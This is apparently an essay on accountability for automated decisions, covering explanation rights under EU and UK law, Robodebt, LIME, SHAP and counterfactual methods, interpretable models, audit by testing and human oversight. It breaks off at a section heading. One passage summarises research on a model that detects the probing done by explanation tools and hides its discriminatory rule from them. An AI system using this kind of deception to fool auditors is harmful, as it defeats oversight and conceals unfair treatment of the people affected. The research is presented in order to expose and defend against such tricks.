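# Accountability for automated decisions beyond explanation: finding bias, human oversight and organisational control

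## What automated decisions are and what it means to answer for them

Banks, employers and public authorities use software to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and whom to investigate for fraud. Some of these programs are a few lines of arithmetic, while others are statistical models with weights derived from many past cases. Organisations value them because they are fast and apply the same criteria to everyone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists both advantages in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), but warns that an error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect many people.

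Someone who receives a bad decision usually wants to know why. Accountability also covers what the reasons alone will not show: whether the software treats one group worse than another, whether anyone on the staff could have stopped the mistake, and who has to repair it.

### Software that decides and software that advises

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without any human judgement that could change it. In decision support, the software supplies a score or a recommendation and a person formally decides. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives a workplace example of each. In the automated example, a factory system predicts how productive a worker will be and sets their pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result. In the decision-support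 example, a clocking-in system shows how many times an employee has been late, and a personnel manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning.

People are involved somewhere in most automated processes, so the legal test for human involvement has to be stricter than that. The ICO does not count designing the system or entering the data as involvement in a decision. The person must step in before the organisation applies the decision, understand the system's limitations and have authority to change the result. Spot checks fail the test because no one judges the unchecked cases. Misjudging whether human involvement is sufficient can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to the EU's rule on automated decisions.

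People's rights also depend on whether a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the safeguards that UK law has required since 5 February 2026 for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They include rights to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. They do not cover decisions in which a human takes a meaningful part, even if AI materially influenced the result, although the public authority remains legally responsible. This excludes many decisions, since *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) observed that public-sector algorithms mostly inform officials and seldom make the final decision alone. Australian privacy law has a wider scope, at least for disclosure. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and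 automated decision-making* (Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, 2026) states that privacy policies must cover computer programs that "make or inform" decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests.

### Written rules and learned models

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule that people had written. To recover overpaid welfare, the Department of Human Services relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the public inquiry. The program took a person's yearly income from tax data, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the figures differed, it raised a debt automatically. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would average $1,000, and so would appear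 to have concealed $1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights without work. According to the Australian Computer Society's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, 526,000 people received debt notices.

Engineers build a learned model by giving a training program many past cases with known outcomes. The program adjusts numerical weights until the inputs predict those outcomes well, so nobody writes the model's rule by hand. The finished model then scores new cases. Busuioc notes that in a deep neural network, millions of weights can contribute to a single result, and that even the system's engineers may be unable to tell which inputs mattered.

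This difference affects what the law covers. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer their outputs, and *Recital 12* in its preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people. The UK provisions on automated decisions can apply to systems that don't use AI, but the ICO does not count simply applying a human rule, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts, as a decision by the system.

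Robodebt is a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction. Any clerk could have explained its one-sentence rule, yet the scheme ran for almost five years. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### One decision from purpose to appeal

In an invented example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The groups differ in a protected characteristic, an attribute such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. A supplier's model flags claims as probably wrong, a caseworker reviews each flag, and the office pays the remaining claims without a further check. The software therefore supports a human decision on the flagged claims but effectively decides the rest alone.

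Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as one that develops a system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An office that built its own model would be both. The caseworker is the reviewer, whose job is to check the outputs and who can change them.

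The decision begins long before any claim arrives, when the office's managers choose a purpose, which is to find wrong claims. "Wrong" could cover only claims for too much money, or also claims for less than the law allows, and the managers' choice limits what the model can find. The office then hands over records of past claims, each with a note of whether it turned out to be wrong. These notes exist only for claims that someone chose to investigate, so the training data reflects earlier caseworkers' habits. The supplier's engineers select the inputs, then train and test a model that gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100.

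A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. If the threshold is 70, every claim that scores 70 or more goes to a caseworker. At 60, the office would catch more wrong claims, but it would also delay more correct ones and need more staff. The managers may choose the threshold themselves or keep the supplier's default. If they keep the default, an engineer at another company has settled a question of benefits policy. Busuioc argues that system designers become policy-makers through choices like this.

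The caseworker opens the flagged claim, looks at the score and the documents, and either confirms the flag or overrides it and pays the claim. If he confirms it, the office stops the payment and writes to the claimant in its own name. She can ask the office to reconsider, and then appeal to a tribunal, an independent body that can set the decision aside. Managers, engineers, the caseworker and the staff who investigated claims years ago have all shaped the outcome, but the claimant knows only the name of the office that wrote to her.

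### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the later work on algorithms takes its idea of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question that account and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

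In the benefits case, the actor could be the office, its director or the supplier, and the forum could be a tribunal, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman or an audit office. Suppose auditors ask the office why so many flags fall on group B. The office's account would cover why it bought the model, how it chose the threshold and what tests it ran. The auditors can ask for figures by group, and press further if the answer is thin, before they reach a judgement. They may have no power to enforce that judgement. Bovens allows for this, since many ombudsmen and audit bodies can only expose and recommend, and parliament must then press the minister, who presses the agency.

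Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. For some, it is enough that an actor reports to the forum, justifies itself and debates with it. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. He counts informal consequences too, such as a ruined reputation. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the same view of AI and adds that sanctions should lead to changes in the system, since their purpose is to improve future conduct. Bovens and Kun seem to be right about automated decisions, because claimants gain very little from a damning audit if the office can go on flagging as before.

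Transparency, by contrast, only requires that information be available. The office could publish all of the model's code even if no body with the power to question the office ever read it. Bovens therefore treats openness only as a precondition of accountability. An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, in one case or in general. The office may include one in what it gives the forum, but it must also justify its own conduct, including its choice to use the model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) attributes the same position to those who work with Bovens's framework, namely that transparency and explainability are necessary but not sufficient. Deborah Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, objects more broadly that the public debate has too narrow an idea of accountability because it concentrates on algorithms and their opacity.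 A forum also needs records of what people and software did, which are the focus of an approach called reviewability. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give a forum an account.

Moral responsibility is the connection between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. Lechterman (2021) reports in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that philosophers disagree about how it relates to accountability. Some think a person must be responsible for something to be accountable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers, thinks a person can owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Her view suits the benefits office better, because its director may have done nothing blameworthy but should still have to answer for the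 model. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty that a court can enforce. Someone can be accountable without being liable, as when a minister has to resign over a scheme for which no court would order him to pay anything.

Lechterman cites an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI itself can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Busuioc rejects this idea for public bodies and places responsibility with the people who build, buy and use the systems. Even if deleting a model is a sensible remedy, the model cannot justify the office's decision to buy it.

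The claimant fits awkwardly into Bovens's scheme because she can bring a case before a tribunal but does not sit on it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, alongside the actor and the forum. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, people harmed by blameworthy conduct are nearly always part of the forum and can demand explanations.

### What an explanation of one flag leaves open

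Consider a claimant from group B whose claim scored 74. The office explains that two changes of address within six months added 20 points and a missing payslip added 15. This explanation is useful to her. If she moved only once, she can have the record corrected. She can send in the missing payslip, which would bring the score down to 59, below the threshold of 70. An adviser could argue that moving house has no bearing on her entitlement.

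Even if every item is accurate, she cannot tell whether the model is biased, meaning that outcomes or errors differ systematically between the groups without a good justification. People in group B may move more often because more of them rent, and address changes would then raise their scores even if their claims are correct. To find out, someone has to compare outcomes for the two groups across all 10,000 claims. If both groups received the same number of flags, a claimant from B would be four times as likely to be flagged as one from A, but that ratio proves little until the correct claims are separated from the wrong ones. The comparison also requires a standard of fairness, which, as Lechterman points out, a theory of accountability cannot supply. Can anyone find bias in such a system, and with what data?

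The explanation doesn't cover what the caseworker did either. The score is 74 whether he studied the file for forty minutes or confirmed the flag in ten seconds. Busuioc argues that anyone who examines a mixed system must look at both the model's output and what the official did with it. This includes checking whether reviewers catch the model's errors or pass them on.

If the flag was wrong, somebody has to put it right, but it is hard to say who is responsible. The caseworker confirmed it, the managers settled on 70, and the supplier's engineers chose to count address changes. Bovens calls the difficulty of working out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct the problem of many hands. Software adds contributors from outside the organisation. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises Maranke Wieringa's analysis, in which several actors owe accounts at different stages of a system's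 life.

An explanation also goes out of date quickly. By the following spring, the supplier may have retrained the model, the mix of claims may have shifted, or caseworkers under pressure may have stopped reading the files. A letter that the office sent in the autumn will not show any of these changes. Someone at the office must be able to notice them, adjust the threshold and, if necessary, switch the model off. What keeps a decision system under the control of the organisation that uses it?

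## The case for explanation and where it falls short

Someone who receives a refusal without reasons cannot tell whether to correct a record, change her plans or go to court. Philosophers who defend a right to explanation start from this loss of control over people's own lives. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, highlight the work of Kate Vredenburgh, who bases the right on "informed self-advocacy". On this view, people need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan around its rules and defend themselves when it gets their case wrong. A lender that gives reasons thereby respects the applicant as someone who can respond to them.

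*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, makes the more practical argument that consumers who don't know the reasons for a decision cannot spot a mistake or discrimination, or judge whether a complaint is worth making. BEUC also expects companies to avoid discriminatory criteria if they know they will have to disclose them.

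Explanations can also expose reasons that nobody would defend. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how researchers noticed that a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient's body. A loan applicant has an immediate legal argument if the lender's explanation lists her sex among the inputs.

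### The right to an explanation in EU law

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company gave CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had carried equal weight, but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

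In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

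The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, so a claimant flagged by a system could rely on it even if a caseworker had confirmed the flag. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026.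 It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so BEUC reads the article as giving way to the GDPR wherever both would apply.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods work

When people cannot read a model directly, they can use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to one result by feeding the model altered records and recording its output.

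A hypothetical lender uses a model that gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and it refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. The score depends only on whether the applicant missed a payment last year and whether they started their job less than a year ago. One applicant did both and scores 70. The first row of the table shows her record, and the rows below show the three possible changes to it.

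| Missed payment | New job | Risk score | Decision | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70 | Refuse | 1 |
| Yes | No | 40 | Approve | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | 30 | Approve | 1/4 |
| No | No | 20 | Approve | 1/16 |

LIME generates altered copies of the applicant's record and obtains the model's score for each. It gives more weight to copies that resemble her, then fits a simple formula to the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the aim as finding the formula g that minimises

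Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's score for it, g(x′) is the simple formula's score and π(x′) is the weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which this example ignores. With the weights in the table, the best formula starts at 7.2 and adds 36 points for a missed payment and 26 for a new job, and LIME would report those two additions. The formula is accurate only near the case it explains. It gives the applicant 69.2, very close to her real score, but it gives 7.2 to someone with neither problem, whose real score is 20.

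SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a reference score, in this case 20 points for an applicant with neither problem, and adds the actual applicant's characteristics one at a time in every possible order. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the score from 20 to 40. If it comes after the new job, it raises the score from 30 to 70. Its contribution is the average of those two increases, 30 points. The new job adds either 10 or 30 points, depending on the order, so its contribution is 20. Together the contributions equal the 50-point difference between the reference score and the applicant's score of 70.

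A counterfactual method looks for a small change that would reverse the decision. The applicant would have scored 30 without the missed payment, or 40 with a longer time in her job, and either change would have secured the loan. The lender could write, "If you had been in your job for a year, we would have approved you." Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures distance between records, and Huang and Grote note that this choice is contentious. A useful method would also favour changes the applicant can make, such as staying in her job, over those she can't, such as undoing a missed payment.

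Counterfactuals have become the standard way to tell people how to get a better result next time. They take little computation, work with any model and do not require the lender to reveal how its model works. They also weaken the objection that a right to explanation would hold software to a higher standard than offices where people make the decisions, since providing a sentence like the lender's requires very little.

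All three methods leave out part of the lender's reasoning. A missed payment alone adds 20 points and a new job alone adds 10, but together they add 50. LIME and SHAP divide the extra 20 points between the two inputs, so an applicant who read either list would not learn how much the combination itself counted against them.

### Models that people can read directly

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A readable model lets the people who use it follow how it reaches a result. Its form depends on the field, and it might be a short list of rules or a points system that a person can add up.

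Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative model with three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

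Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age, income or prior offences. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the faults they found in the data. Simple models also reduce clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

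The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be a strong competitor. But Rudin also reports that readable and standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well. Credit, benefits and recruitment forms contain similar data, so her argument plausibly extends to them, though less clearly to systems that process free-text applications. She acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies selling secret predictions would lose money.

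For that reason she considers a legal mandate that would bar organisations from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. A weaker version would require the model's seller to publish the accuracy of readable alternatives. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not first have to prove that a good readable model exists.

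### False and falsified explanations

A post-hoc explanation is a simplified copy of a model, and the copy can be wrong. Rudin argues that if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know whether her case is one of them. Even a copy that predicts the same results may use different factors to do so. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. COMPAS may not use race, only factors that correlate with it.

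Slack and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately make explanations false. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart, then wrote programs that applied a discriminatory rule to real records and switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged a record as artificial. The discriminatory rule was based purely on race for two datasets and purely on sex for a third, which covered German loan applicants.

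On the COMPAS data, the trick made LIME rank an irrelevant feature first in every test case, while the program still classified all the real defendants by race. It worked less often against SHAP, where the irrelevant feature displaced race in 84% of cases, or 67% when the harmless rule used two features. In the SHAP test, the detector also misclassified some real records as artificial, so the program matched its discriminatory rule in only 91% of cases.

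Defenders of explanation can reply that fooling an explanation method takes a determined cheat, and that better methods may catch one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* reports that programs built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so checking with both would help. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to foil this kind of attack. An auditor with real case records would not need any of these methods, because comparing the program's decisions by race would expose the bias.

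Explanations can also be false without such engineering. In CK's case, the Viennese court saw clear indications that Dun & Bradstreet's information contradicted the facts. The score the company gave her indicated very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation, provided the organisation actually uses the model it shows people.

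### When methods disagree about the same case

Even honest analysts can produce conflicting reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

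The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS, and stronger still on news text. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images.

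Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. LIME gave the invented applicant's missed payment 36 points and SHAP gave it 30, because LIME describes the model's behaviour near her record while SHAP divides up the distance from a reference applicant. Nearly all the data scientists said that such numbers were not comparable. They worried about differences in the top features, their order and their direction, which are what a refusal letter would contain. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose, so an applicant's official reasons could depend on an analyst's habits.

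A more technical reply, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to make agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement remains. This would keep applicants from receiving contradictory letters, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Short, readable models mostly avoid the disagreement problem. With the CORELS rules, for example, anyone can see which rule applied to a defendant without choosing an explanation method.

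### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even if the lender could explain its model perfectly, it could have trained another, equally accurate model that refused the same applicant because of her rent, or approved her. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, equally accurate models often produce conflicting scores for the importance of each feature. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines pairs of models that reach the same decision on apparently different grounds, but warns that differing feature scores do not prove that the models work differently inside. Like other explanations, the scores may not be faithful to how a model works.

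Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this variation into an argument an applicant could use. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and all perform about equally well. If 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her, at least 30 of them misjudge what her data warrant, whichever answer is correct. If her data are accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, the chance that this model misjudged her is therefore at least 30%. An explanation of the model in use would not reveal this disagreement between models.

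Defenders can fairly say that the explanation still describes the model that made the decision, and that an explanation of a human judgement doesn't rule out a colleague judging differently either. Multiplicity also gives organisations room to improve. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search equally accurate models for a less discriminatory one. Other methods, such as those in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), are meant to reduce the conflict between the models' predictions. Both approaches require the organisation to consider models other than the one it trained first.

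Readable models have this limit too. Two short rule lists can be equally accurate and still produce different decisions about the same person. Outsiders can at least compare the two lists and ask why the organisation chose one over the other.

### What one case cannot show about a group

Finding bias requires results from many cases, as in the example of the benefits office's 10,000 claims. Readable models only partly remove this need. Anyone who reads the CORELS rules can see that they treat men and women aged 18 to 20 differently. But readers cannot tell from the rules how often "more than three prior offences" applies to Black and white defendants, because that depends on who has a record. Slack and colleagues, citing earlier work, also say that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model when harmless-looking inputs correlate with race or sex.

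Huang and Grote reply, with good reason, that explanation was never meant for this purpose. They separate the justification of a model as a whole from the information that one person needs to challenge one decision. Experts should test and monitor the model, and the public should be assured that they have done so. Developers can publish a model card, a short document that describes the model's performance and the value judgements behind its design. The burden of proof also differs, since the organisation must show that its model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision must find the error herself.

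Another reply is to put group information into the explanation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions without help, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its bias. The paper reports that the added explanations made decisions fairer. But the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment tested how people respond to information about bias, not whether anyone can supply it accurately, which would require measuring the bias first.

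### The process around the model

An explanation of the model leaves out the people and procedures around it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes opacity, where a person doesn't know the reason for a decision about her, from "explanation without evidence", where she has been given a reason but cannot verify or challenge it. Current research and regulation concentrate on opacity. A company can satisfy an explanation requirement and still offer no way to appeal.

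CK's dispute shows how little a right to an explanation can achieve by itself. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. The decision became final, but the company supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application for enforcement because it considered the company's earlier answer sufficient. She challenged the rejection in court, and her case led to the European ruling of February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 decision.

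BEUC accepts that explanations need to be backed by enforcement and proposes a two-step process. A consumer would first request an explanation under Article 86, then complain to a market surveillance authority if the answer suggested a breach of the AI Act. The explanation would have to be detailed enough to reveal, for example, that nobody effectively supervised the system. Article 86 helps because it covers the system's role in the procedure as well as the elements of the decision. But a benefits office could truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every flag without mentioning that he spends ten seconds on each. Checking that statement would require the records that reviewability calls for. Robodebt's one-sentence rule showed that readable models don't remove this limit.

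### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse, meaning advice about what to change to get a different result next time, than to giving applicants grounds to overturn a refusal they think is wrong. Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment, but the lender confused her with someone of the same name. A letter telling her that she would have been approved after a year in her job would be true, but it would draw her attention away from the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and propose letting people test their own changes on the model, up to a fixed number of attempts.

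Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose the explanation method LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. If she is right to find this absurd, the model is inaccurate for some cases like hers, but it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for a method that finds sufficient conditions for a decision. Other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards: data errors that changed the result, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never considered. For example, a student whose work was flagged as cheating by software could produce her earlier drafts. An explanation may help someone find such evidence, but it does not supply it.

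Studies with users suggest that explanations have some value, especially when someone helps the person who receives them. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging a welfare fraud detection system. They found that explanations could help counsellors identify reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with clients. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how distressing the information could be for clients. Human intervention remained crucial. The study was qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how many more challenges would succeed.

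Other recent experiments are less relevant to whether explanations help people appeal. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with AI assistance, and counterfactuals generally lowered their understanding of the information on screen. These participants were in the reviewer's position, as were those who saw explanations in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation and found that their effectiveness depended heavily on the context and the user. People who prefer one style may still be no better at spotting a wrong decision. A more direct test would give explanations to a random half of the people a lender or benefits office had refused, and count how many in each half got a wrong decision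 reversed.

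## Four views on what accountability needs besides explanation

People who agree that explanation is not enough disagree about what else accountability needs. Some want to test what a system does. Others want a person to make the final decision. A third group wants the organisation to justify the system before using it, and a fourth thinks some decisions should never be left to software, whatever the safeguards. These views rest on different assumptions about how software, staff and institutions behave.

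### Test what the system does

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model makes the decision, because investigators can experiment on a model. Suppose a firm turns a woman down for a sales job and she suspects that the manager prefers men. He may lie about his reasons or not know them, because people often choose automatically and make up their reasons afterwards. If a model had rejected her, investigators could change the sex on her application, leave everything else alone and see whether the result changed. They could then do the same for every other applicant.

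Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a learned model will do by reading its code. Their method concentrates on the choices its builders had to make about the outcome to predict, the inputs, and the training data and procedure. The training program then produces the model more or less mechanically, so any gap between men and women must come from one of those choices or from differences that existed before anyone applied.

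A police force might train a hiring model on the records of past officers. If managers set it to predict arrests, it will favour applicants who are likely to make many arrests over those who would get on well with residents. A human recruiter can keep his idea of a good officer vague, but the program needs a definite target. Investigators can ask whether that target was reasonable and compare it with the employer's past conduct. A firm that claims to value punctuality above everything will struggle to defend that claim if it never considered punctuality in appraisals or promotions.

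Hidden tampering is harder to spot, but investigators who have the data can train their own model. If it predicts much better than the firm's, the firm either did poor work or interfered with the result. Investigators can also run the firm's training program on invented records in which Black workers outperform white ones, and check whether the resulting model still prefers white applicants.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that using race in a model can help correct for bias, whereas discrimination law often tries to keep race out of decisions. Suppose some teachers write weaker references for Black pupils. A college's model can adjust its predictions to reflect that these pupils do better than their references suggest, but only if it has information about race.

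*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) addresses the worry that an organisation may announce one rule and apply another. The paper uses the term procedural regularity for the consistent application of an announced rule. Publishing the code would not prove procedural regularity, because few people can read code and the published program may not be the one the organisation ran. Fraudsters could also study the code to avoid detection.

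Their alternative relies on cryptography. Before the first claim arrives, the invented benefits office would run its model and threshold through a function that produces a short string of characters, called a commitment, and publish the string. Outsiders could learn nothing about the model from the string, but the office could not swap in another model later, because only the original would match. For each claim, the office would also commit to the claimant's record and to the result. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that the committed model, applied to the committed record, gives the committed result, without revealing any of the three.

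If the claimant appeals, the tribunal can order the office to open the envelopes. If the office refuses, everyone will know that it has misbehaved, and the tribunal can assume that the contents would count against it. The office can also prove facts about the rule, for example that a score would have been the same if the claimant's sex had been different. In the US diversity visa lottery, officials could choose one starting value in public, perhaps by drawing ping-pong balls, and generate every random number from it, so that others could repeat the draw and check it.

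These tests mostly serve experts and official bodies. *Beyond Explanation* would extend them to the people affected, who could submit altered versions of their own records and use the results as evidence in an appeal. Huang and Grote similarly propose allowing a limited number of attempts. In the riskiest areas, *Beyond Explanation* would let only licensed representatives run the tests, on behalf of the people affected. It also acknowledges that evidence is useless if the law does not recognise the claim. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants' side had full access to the algorithm and still lost, because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability.

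The case for testing depends on the organisation keeping its training data and recording its objective, and on an independent party having access to both. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also point out that stored data will be incomplete, because outcomes are known only for people who were selected. A firm has no performance records for the women it never hired, just as the benefits office does not know which of its uninvestigated claims were wrong. Comparing groups also requires a measure of fairness, and these measures can conflict.

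Procedural regularity has a more basic limit. Kroll and colleagues say that proving a rule was applied consistently does not make it good policy. Robodebt's managers could have proved that they applied the same averaging rule to everyone, but the debts would still have been unlawful. The method catches an office that secretly departs from its rule, which is a real danger but not what went wrong in Robodebt.

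### Keep a person in charge of the decision

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons why this might make decisions fairer. The most familiar is that people can catch mistakes. When border police use software to pick out possible criminals from airline passenger records, the software gives only probabilities, so an officer reviews its analysis before anyone investigates a traveller further.

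Another reason to have a person check the output is that someone must answer for the result. If a doctor has to confirm a diagnosis that software suggests, the patient has a person to hold responsible for a harmful error. Software can't pay compensation or be deterred by penalties, but both doctors and hospitals can. So some person or organisation must be answerable, though not necessarily the one who checks the output.

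The best reason, I would suggest to any reader inclined to dismiss the others, concerns individual circumstances.

A teacher may talk to a pupil who keeps failing and find that he has an undiagnosed learning disability or spends his evenings looking after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or assess him differently. A program that applies the same marking standard to everyone would penalise him for problems it has no information about.

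This argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake by its own standards. Judges, social workers and benefits staff apply policies with vague or conflicting aims to situations legislators did not foresee. Fixed rules help them treat people alike, and discretion lets them respond to unusual cases. However, the teacher talked to the pupil as well as overriding a mark. A caseworker who sees only a score and a file has the authority to make an exception but may never learn that one is needed.

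Human oversight depends on reviewers having the time, knowledge and confidence to disagree with the software, and on their disagreements improving the results. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rely too heavily on a system or lack the time and expertise to challenge it, but still consider the extra check preferable from a regulator's point of view.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that human review makes sense at scale, arguing that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly could have had them make the decisions themselves. This is slightly overstated, since the benefits office saves work by reviewing only the claims its model flags. But that saving depends on leaving the other claims unreviewed, including any underpayments among them.

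### Make the institution justify the system

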